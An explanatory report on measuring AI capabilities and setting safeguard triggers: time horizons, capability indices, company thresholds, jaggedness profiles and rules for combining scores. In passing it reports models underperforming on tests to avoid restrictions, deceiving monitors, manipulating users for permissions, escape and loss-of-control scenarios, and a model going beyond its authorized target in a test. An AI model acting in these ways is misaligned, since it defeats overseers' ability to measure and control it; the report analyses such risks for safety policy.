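A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI is usually several times faster. An AI with that horizon doesn't necessarily succeed half the time at every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone worried about a particular dangerous task would need to know which of these groups it was in.

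The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its November tests added some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

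Even within software, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

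The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions behind them and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress.

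This would be a serious problem for a rule that required stronger safeguards at, say, 8 hours. But none of the company thresholds described below refers to a time horizon. Time horizons help people judge a model but don't oblige anyone to act.

### One score from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues favor it for tracking progress because it remains informative as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard, and because Epoch can add new ones.

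Like the Human Development Index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can give the same score to very different cases. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at reading images may tie with one that is fairly good at both. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different selection and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI". A rule that set a limit of 160 points would therefore have to specify which version of the index it used.

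No threshold in the three companies' frameworks names a level of such an index, so it too informs judgment and isn't a trigger.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

The companies mostly describe their own capability thresholds in words, with separate thresholds for each danger. The table shows the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, shortened and partly paraphrased.

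| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" beyond the tools of 2021 | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Can significantly help people make them | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people | No published equivalent |
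| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws | Adds "expected harm at severe scale" by helping with high-impact attacks |
| Automated AI research | "Double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation | High-speed progress: a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

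OpenAI also has a Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model would cross it if, for example, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent.

The same ability can cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result. A model that could automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended network would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Google DeepMind's if, for instance, very few people had access to it. It couldn't cross Anthropic's, because Anthropic dropped the cyberattack category in February 2026, though the company still tests for cyber abilities. Anterola and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing the frameworks' wording, without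 testing one model under all three.

The thresholds for known weapons are much closer to each other, but similar wording doesn't settle when a model has crossed them. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, taken "at face value", its threshold for new weapons described its model Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already". It considered this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording. OpenAI, by contrast, treated GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a trigger that needs this much interpretation protects less against hindsight than a fixed limit does.

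### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

The thresholds for AI research look more numerical, but they also differ. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, which it explains as two years of progress in one. OpenAI's is progress at five times the usual speed, sustained for "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI's threshold is fifteen months of progress in three, and both thresholds amount to a year more progress than usual. But a steady doubling would cross Anthropic's threshold after a year and never cross OpenAI's.

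Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold using OpenAI's faster pace. A company would cross it if its models' scores on a capability index rose at least five times as fast as a fixed earlier trend for at least three months. They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier.

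- The new pace was 16 ÷ 134 × 365, or 43.6 points a year.
- Anthropic's models had previously gained 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- The new pace was therefore 2.7 times the old one, well short of five.

The measured jump was more than twofold, which is above the factor in Anthropic's threshold and below the one in OpenAI's. This doesn't show that Mythos crossed Anthropic's threshold, which also requires automation to be a plausible cause. A large increase in computing power could produce the same jump.

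The proposal compares each model with a fixed period because a moving baseline would hide steady acceleration. But the rule detects a jump only after it has happened, and a developer could lower its measured pace by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues think outside audits may be necessary, partly because of this risk of delayed releases.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question from inside the company. According to Newsroom America, it found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there, the same factor as in Anthropic's threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check how strong the case for this doubling is because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

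A capability test can't show how much research AI actually does, or whether anyone is still checking it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes at least 14 measures. The table groups 11 of them by what they could help establish.

| Question | Measures |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests on AI research tasks; randomized trials comparing people and AI |
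| How much does it do in practice? | Staff surveys; researchers' use of time; number of researchers; division of computing power; share of spending that goes to capital |
| Do people still oversee it? | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; reviews of how well oversight worked; incidents of AI subversion; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |

Chan and colleagues are especially concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. A benchmark score would rise whether automation narrowed this gap or widened it. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers better monitoring tools and more time to use them. It could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or by leaving fewer people who understand the system well enough to notice a mistake.

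They argue that no single measure tracks automation or its effects perfectly, so people should read several together. For example, if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while human reviewers missed more of the AI's errors, this would be much more worrying than either change alone. They want companies and outside organizations to start tracking these measures, with governments receiving some of them confidentially. They offer the measures mainly as evidence for decisions about safeguards, not as ready-made triggers.

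### How uneven the abilities are

OpenAI's figures show large differences within AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often its agents finish tasks without human help. The estimates for October 2026 were 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, so an average would not be accurate for either.

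They also completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23 and 13 percent in March. The October results suggest a 50 percent time horizon of roughly two hours for OpenAI's research work, about the same as GPT-5 had reached on METR's more clearly defined tasks the year before.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. Its benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converts capability index scores into time horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly. Real research tasks are also less clearly defined than benchmark tasks, and the companies may count success differently. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat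 a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI can do inside a company.

Abilities in biology are similarly uneven, and this directly affects safeguards. According to Anterola and colleagues, leading models had reached the ceiling on written questions about the early planning of a biological attack by July 2026. The models scored about 52 percent on a test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. Results were less dramatic in trials that came closer to a whole project. In Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's protocol scores by 1.82. The next model tested multiplied them by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2, and a later one seemed slightly less helpful.

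The trials were small, and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so the differences between models may be due to chance. A model that recognizes a safety trial might also perform worse than it could. But the results fit Karnofsky's warning about easy tests, since models would have set off a trigger tied to the written questions long before one tied to the whole project.

A model can also be uneven on the same task, giving a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours. Even a model that is right 97 percent of the time would be right five times in a row only 86 percent of the time, if its errors were independent. This inconsistency makes a model less reliable for long unsupervised work, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can check the answer and try again.

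### How much benchmark scores rise together

Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others too. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared dozens of public language models on standard benchmarks. A single underlying score accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in their results. The capability index shows a similar pattern over time. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that its growth rate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks it includes.

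This is a good argument for having a general score. If a new model scores far above its predecessor on ten benchmarks, it will probably also do better on an eleventh that nobody has run yet, and its developer would be wise to test its dangerous abilities again. But the correlation may be weaker among the best models than it looks, because Ruan and colleagues compared models of very different sizes. If a school tested children aged 5 to 15, reading and arithmetic scores would rise together mainly because the older children were better at both. That correlation wouldn't help much in predicting whether the better reader of two 15-year-olds was also better at arithmetic.

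Abilities can also improve at the same rate and remain far apart. METR found that time horizons in other fields were growing exponentially, much as in software, but from different starting points. If horizons in two fields both double every four months and one is 16 times as long as the other, the shorter one will stay 16 months behind. A developer could use the general trend to predict when it will need a safeguard, but would still have to test each field to learn how capable its AI is there now.

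The rates may also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields, a computer can check answers, which makes it easier to train models on those tasks. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### A profile and an index of jaggedness

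None of the raw scores above shows whether an AI system is jagged, because people find some tasks harder than others too. Writing code to serve a model may simply be more difficult than monitoring a training run. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring each ability relative to people. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, but the proposal isn't company policy. They calculate each score as

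score = (model's result − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. The standard deviation measures how widely people's results are spread. The comparison group can be ordinary adults or experts, depending on the task. Scores beyond a limit, such as 3 or −3, count as that limit so that one extreme result doesn't dominate.

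The full set of scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index reduces the profile to one number, the standard deviation of the scores. An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on everything scored.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Gemini models and two tests. On the 15-question mathematics test, humans averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On the visual reasoning test, they averaged 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

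| Model | Mathematics result | Score | Visual reasoning result | Score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two scores, the standard deviation is half the distance between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are 3.01 apart, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, for 0.91. Both models are old, and two tests are far too few for a useful profile, so the example only shows how the method works.

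It also shows why a lower index doesn't mean less danger: the index measures only how uneven a model's abilities are. The newer model did better on both tests, but its index fell because its weaker ability improved more. A model that matched the human average in everything would have an index of 0, and so would one that was three standard deviations above that average in everything.

The tests can affect the result. Perfect marks would score 2.50 in mathematics but only 1.57 in visual reasoning, because people's average there is closer to full marks. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore still have an index of 0.47. The choice of abilities also affects the result. Morris and colleagues consider using 10 to 20 broad mental abilities, or practical skills from lists ranging from 232 work activities to about 14,000 skills. If a profile had five entries for programming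 and one for biology, programming would count five times as much as biology.

It is unclear whether AI systems would be more dangerous with more uneven abilities or more even ones. Morris and colleagues point out that a very uneven system could be extremely good at one dangerous thing while lacking the common sense to avoid an accident. But its weaknesses might force it to depend on people, whereas a more even system could carry out a long plan alone. They suggest that the more even system may therefore pose a greater risk of loss of control, though they call for research to test this.

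The profile is more useful for safety than the index. Developers mostly use their frameworks to look for peaks in particular dangerous abilities, and Morris and colleagues would also track the general level of ability below those peaks. A biological or cyber attack usually requires a combination of reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge, so improving a model's weakest ability may matter more than further improving its strongest.

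## What different ways of combining measures would do with uneven AI profiles

A developer with separate scores for several abilities still needs a rule for combining the scores to decide when to act. The choice of rule matters little for an AI system that is equally good at everything, but it matters a lot for one with uneven abilities. The three hypothetical systems below illustrate this with invented scores from 0 to 10.

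| System | Long-task autonomy | AI research | Cyber offense | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

System A can work by itself for a long time but is poor at everything else. System B is moderately good at everything. System C is excellent at research and hacking but soon gets off track on long tasks. Suppose a combined score of 5 or more triggers stronger safeguards.

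| Combination rule | A | B | C | Safeguards for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy alone | 8 | 5 | 2 | A and B |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.5 | 5 | 5.25 | B and C |
| Geometric mean | 2.8 | 5 | 4.4 | B |
| Highest score | 8 | 5 | 8 | A, B and C |
| Lowest score | 2 | 5 | 2 | B |
| At least two scores of 5 or more | one | four | two | B and C |

Every rule leads to safeguards for B, because all its scores are 5. The rules give different results for A and C, and only the rule that uses the highest score leads to safeguards for both. A developer that looked only at autonomy would restrict A but not C, even though C is much better at hacking. Measuring how uneven each system's scores are wouldn't resolve these differences either, because the standard deviation is about the same for A (2.6) and C (2.8).

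### What each rule assumes about danger

Acting on the highest score makes sense if one ability is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants to break into a company's network can use C's hacking skill and do the long-term planning themselves, so C's low autonomy score does not protect the company. The proposed hurricane severity scale is based on the same reasoning, because a high storm surge can drown people even when the wind is weak.

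OpenAI used to give a whole model the highest of its category ratings. The *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, so its overall rating was medium. In the persuasion tests, the model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. The medium rating didn't delay the release, because only a high rating would have. Under a stricter policy, though, the release could have depended on persuasion, the least clear-cut of the four results.

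Acting on the lowest score makes sense if causing the harm requires every measured ability. Suppose that to escape human control, a system would have to work alone for weeks, improve its own software, break into other computers and fool the people who monitor it. A would probably fail at three of these and C at two. B might manage all four, so its moderate scores would be more worrying than C's excellent ones.

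An average makes sense if strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Sometimes it does, since a skilled hacker may be able to switch off a monitoring program and then has less need to deceive anyone. But the arithmetic mean also requires a point to be worth the same whichever ability it comes from, which is much harder to believe. If testers had given C a 7 instead of an 8 for both research and hacking, its mean would have dropped from 5.25 to 4.75, and C would not have triggered the safeguards despite two scores still well above 5. The geometric mean allows less compensation, but it still lets points for one ability offset missing points for another.

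A rule could instead count how many scores reach 5, much as the UN counts criteria for its list of least developed countries. Such a rule avoids this trade, but it assumes that any two of the abilities are dangerous together and that none is dangerous alone. It also ignores how far each score is above or below 5, so a system with a 10 for cyber offense and a 4 for everything else would not need safeguards under it.

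The rules also respond differently when a developer adds a test. Suppose the developer also tests persuasion, and B and C both score 3. B's arithmetic mean falls to 4.6 and C's to 4.8, so neither system needs safeguards any more, though neither has become less capable. B's geometric mean and lowest score also fall below 5. A developer could therefore get out of its commitments by testing more things if the rule uses an average or the lowest score. An extra test can't remove a reason for safeguards if the rule uses the highest score or the count, though it can add one.

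### Whether loss of control needs one ability or several

Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that might contribute to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and making copies of itself. They say that experts disagree about which combination would be needed and at what level, but they expect a system to need several of these abilities together, over a long period and outside the laboratory.

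Even researchers who agree that an ability matters may disagree about its parts, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. For example, many consider it dangerous for a system to spread and sustain itself without people, but they differ on whether it would have to copy itself to do so. Stix and colleagues also point out that developers usually set a separate threshold for each ability, which misses cases where two abilities are each below their thresholds but dangerous in combination.

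Experiments haven't settled this, because researchers have mostly tested the abilities one at a time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control. The evidence that AI systems have six of these properties, including strategic deception, was weak. The evidence on self-replication was conflicting, and there was slightly more evidence against situational awareness (which includes knowing when a test is under way) than for it. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so newer ones may well differ.

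The lack of tests on combinations of abilities is a more lasting problem. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system may need situational awareness before it can reliably copy itself or do badly on a test on purpose. If so, a high score for either of those abilities would mean much less in a system without situational awareness. Harmless-looking skills such as searching the web might also make a dangerous ability more useful. Rating abilities separately could therefore make loss of control look either more or less likely than it is.

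The abilities required also depend on how control is lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Such a system would not have to deceive its developers or break out of their computers, so low scores for deception and hacking would offer little reassurance. It also singles out models with the strongest hacking abilities, such as Claude Mythos, for continuous monitoring in case they are eventually used to run fully autonomous attackers. That is a reason to act on one high score before the others rise.

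Morris and colleagues' two suggestions about jagged systems favor opposite rules. If the main worry is a narrow expert without common sense, C is the most worrying of the three systems, and a developer should look at the highest score. If the main worry is instead an evenly capable system that can manage without people, B is the most worrying, and the lowest score is the better guide.

The first suggestion is about misuse and accidents and the second is about loss of control, so a developer could accept both and use a different rule for each danger. But the second suggestion is reassuring about C only if C lacks an ability it would need to cause a loss of control. If C doesn't need deception, its developer would be wrong to be reassured by its score of 3. The developer could also make the opposite mistake and treat C as dangerous when C is harmless because it is very bad at something essential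 that nobody has thought to test.

A further weakness of using the lowest score as a trigger is that a single low result keeps safeguards off. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. If B did this on one test, its lowest score would fall below 5. It would have to do badly on all four tests to avoid a trigger based on the highest score.

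The other weakness is that a rule that looks at one system at a time can't detect what systems could do together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither could reach it alone. Its proof uses an example of two abilities that are harmless separately but together make a third possible. Suppose a long cyberattack requires both autonomy and hacking. A scores 2 on hacking and C scores 2 on autonomy, so neither could carry out the attack alone. But if A ran the operation and passed the hacking to C, the pair could have an 8 for both, though they might not work together this smoothly.

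A developer that relied only on the lowest score would have to be confident that every ability on its list was necessary, that every low score was genuine, and that no other system would supply the missing abilities. Nobody can currently be confident of all three for loss of control. Using the highest score requires less knowledge, but it would put full safeguards on A, whose only strength is that it can keep working.

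### A separate response to each score

The developer can give each of the four abilities its own trigger and response instead of combining their scores into one decision. The responses in this table are only examples.

| Score of 5 or more | Systems | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-task autonomy | A and B | Limit how long the system works without a person checking |
| AI research | B and C | Have more people review its research, and track the pace of progress |
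| Cyber offense | B and C | Offer hacking help only to approved users |
| Deception | B | Stop relying on the system's own account of what it did |

A now gets one new safeguard, C gets two and B gets all four. C does long tasks badly, so its users face no limit on them, and A has little hacking skill, so its users don't have to apply for access to it. The developer also doesn't need to know how much autonomy is equivalent to a given amount of deception.

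Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of 12 companies' safety policies, which found that nine had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI has changed its approach since GPT-4o. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the second version of the company's framework, compares the models with a "High" threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The areas no longer include persuasion, which had determined GPT-4o's overall rating.

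Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines the lowest-score and highest-score rules. For each kind of danger, Google looks for foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need. A model must have every ability in the set to reach a threshold, as under the lowest-score rule, but reaching any one threshold is enough, as under the highest-score rule.

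The responses also depend on the type of danger. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. If a model crosses an AI research threshold, the requirement also covers high-risk uses inside the company, which makes sense because that is where the model would be speeding up research.

Separate triggers can still miss a dangerous combination. In the table above, a system that scores 4 on everything would need no new safeguards, although it might be able to do a little of everything that an escape requires. The developer could add a trigger for particular combinations, such as a score of at least 4 for both autonomy and deception. Google's framework has a single tracked level named for both stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that would be more worrying together. But four abilities make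 six pairs, and the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues reviewed make 28, so a developer would have to choose which pairs to test.

### How false alarms add up

Each new trigger also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a system is safe in every respect, each of four tests gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time (another invented figure), and the errors are independent. The chance that all four tests clear the system is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81.5 percent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 18.5 percent, nearly four times as high as with one test.

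| Number of tests | At least one false alarm | At least two false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Impossible |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

A developer that ran the four tests on four safe versions of a model in a year would have a 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests' errors were independent. Real tests often share methods, so their errors would probably coincide more often, which would make the chance somewhat lower. If the tests always gave false alarms together, the chance would stay at 5 percent however many tests there were.

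With four tests, requiring two alarms before acting nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also means ignoring a system with one dangerous ability whenever the other tests correctly raise no alarm. Setting a higher alarm threshold for each test has a similar drawback. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent, each of the four tests could raise a false alarm only about 1.3 percent of the time, and a test with a higher threshold will usually miss more real dangers.

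Missed dangers follow the opposite pattern. Suppose a system has all four dangerous abilities, and each test fails to detect its ability 20 percent of the time. A developer that acts on any single alarm will miss this system only if all four tests fail, about once in 625 times, while one that waits for all four alarms will miss it 59 percent of the time.

All six rules in the earlier table led to safeguards for B, but only because its scores were exactly 5. If imperfect tests made each measured score equally likely to come out slightly above or slightly below 5, the rule that uses the highest score would lead to safeguards 94 percent of the time, and the rule that uses the lowest would do so only 6 percent of the time.

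The number of false alarms a developer should accept depends on how much harm each one does. If each measure triggers its own response, a false alarm about autonomy might only mean that a person checks the system's work more often, whereas the same mistake could delay the whole release if a single trigger controls all safeguards. Separate triggers may therefore produce more false alarms than a single average and still do less harm.

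False alarms also do less harm if the first alarm only leads to a closer look. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that developers typically use in sequence. The first identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm, and the second determines whether the model, with safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. If the closer look cleared nine in ten of the safe systems flagged, the false alarm rate would fall from 18.5 percent to just under 2 percent. But the closer look could also clear some dangerous systems.

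It is hard to tell how often false alarms happen in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because a new model had set off an early warning, or because they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Some of these may have been false alarms, but if nothing bad happened afterwards, that could mean either the model was never dangerous or the safeguards worked.

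Testing also takes time and money. Google limits the work by fully assessing a new leading model before its first release, then repeating the assessment for later versions only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier conclusion. It judges this partly from general benchmarks, where scores might hardly change when a jagged model improves sharply in one dangerous area.

### More room to argue

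Every separate trigger needs its own definition, and companies often leave the definitions vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that a threshold for attacks on well-defended targets may not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. C might cross that threshold when an expert uses it but not when a novice does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research was fairly precise about how much progress had to speed up but did not indicate how the company would measure the speedup.

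Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a model sets off an early alert but Google judges that it is still far from the real threshold and its risks are acceptable, Google may change the alert level as part of its response. This is reasonable if the alert was badly set, and it prevents the same false alarm from recurring. But it also lets a company move a trigger after seeing the result, which setting the trigger in advance was supposed to prevent.

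People can still dispute a single number's formula or the tests behind it. But with separate triggers, a company can accept those whose responses cost it little and contest the one that would delay its product. If it had to publish each score, the agreed response and its reasons for any exception, outsiders could at least see when this happened.

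## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Lessons from hurricanes or software flaws apply to AI only so far as AI resembles them. A few researchers have borrowed from other fields. Koessler and colleagues look to aviation and nuclear power for examples of risk limits. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) look to military planning in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND. The parallels between AI and hurricanes, pandemics, readiness levels or software flaws are inferences from the facts about each.

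### A low number can reassure people wrongly

Hurricane Ike's category 2 rating did not reflect its 15 to 20 feet of storm surge. A rating for one AI ability can mislead people in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated Sol below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also rated Sol High for biology and chemistry and Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity, so anyone who saw only the self-improvement rating might have thought the model fairly harmless.

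This part of the comparison is the easiest to defend, but it supports only the modest claim that a low score in one area is a poor reason to skip tests in another. The claim that Ike's category kept people at home is a guess, and there doesn't seem to be a documented case of an AI disaster that followed from a reassuring score. A low score on a broad index is also evidence of weakness, because models that do badly on most tests tend to do badly on the next one.

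### Measuring what is easy to measure

Computers score METR's time-horizon tests. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, says computer-scored tests leave out tasks that depend on other tasks or other people, goals that change along the way, and results whose quality people dispute. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones they care about. Naam likewise argues that automatic scoring favors clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

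Convenience explains less about the hurricane scale than about AI tests. Wind speed seems a similar choice in one respect, since forecasters can state it without knowing which coast a storm will hit. But Herbert Saffir started from wind because he was studying damage to buildings, and in the 1970s forecasters found central pressure much easier to measure.

In one respect the problem is worse for AI, because the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on, whereas measuring a hurricane's wind has no effect on the wind. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. This method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The abilities with the best tests therefore probably improve fastest, so a chart of them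 would overstate progress in other abilities.

Software skill, however, is itself dangerous. Hacking and much AI research consist largely of software work, so a good software test may measure those dangers more directly than wind speed measures flooding. Evaluators are also trying to measure judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to be hard to establish. Long tasks are also expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

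### The same system in different settings

Stix and colleagues recommend reducing the risk of losing control of an AI system by managing its setting, because researchers don't yet understand how the system's abilities and tendencies contribute to that risk. They divide the setting into the system's use and environment, the tools and resources available to it, and its permission to use them. For example, a model with access to a company's payroll might be allowed to read the records but not change them.

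Safeguards are also part of the setting. SecureBio, which tests AI for biological risks, compared several variants of the same model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the safeguards meant for public use, the model refused to help with evading biological screening throughout the tests. When OpenAI switched off the filters around an early variant, the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request even without the filters. The biology benchmarks showed no distinct jump in ability over earlier models, so a trigger based only on them would have missed the weakness in the early variant's own safeguards.

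Hurricane Ike would have brought far less water to Palm Beach than it brought to Texas, and the harm an AI system can do also depends on its setting. But a coast changes slowly, so forecasters can map it and reuse the map for years. An assessment of an AI system's setting can go out of date very quickly, because a company can give the system a new tool in an afternoon, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the developer's filters.

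The setting is also more useful for AI policy than for hurricane policy because people can make it safer, whereas they can't change the depth of the sea off Texas. If a system doesn't need to change payroll records, removing that permission reduces the harm it can do, however capable it is. But a very capable system might change its own setting. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate users into granting them more tools and permissions. In that case, a good score for the setting wouldn't make up for a worrying score for ability.

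### Calibration without past disasters

The designers of the hurricane severity scale could test it on 90 past landfalls, and the designers of EPSS had 6.4 million records of attempted attacks. No loss-of-control disaster has happened, so nobody can fit a scale to past cases. Sarma and colleagues find a similar gap in forecasts of advanced AI, too few of which have come due to show which methods are reliable.

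Researchers don't even agree on what they would be recording. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions of loss of control require an AI system more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. Some imply that people can't regain control, and others allow for recovery. Their own proposal has three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
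- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

These boundaries come from a plot of 12 scenarios taken from other publications. Each scenario is placed by severity and persistence on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, with economic impact as a stand-in for both. The boundaries could help people tell a minor malfunction from an emergency. But the points are scenarios, so the plot can't show how likely each one is or what test score would give warning of it.

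Aviation shows that an industry can set limits for events too rare to count. The US limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft type that flew 5 million hours a year would take 200 years to fly that long, so its maker can't use crash records to check that it meets the limit. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing during an hour of flight, and any one of them is enough to land safely, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

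AI developers can't yet do this reliably. They don't have good estimates of how often the parts fail, and the parts may not fail independently. A model that had learned to deceive one monitoring program might deceive a second one in the same way, so two monitors could be little better than one.

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners don't wait for agreement on probabilities. Governments prepare for an attack on Taiwan or another September 11, even if they think these events are unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. This is a good argument for preparing safeguards early, but it is less useful for deciding which test result should trigger them.

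Smaller incidents provide some data. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built in response to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

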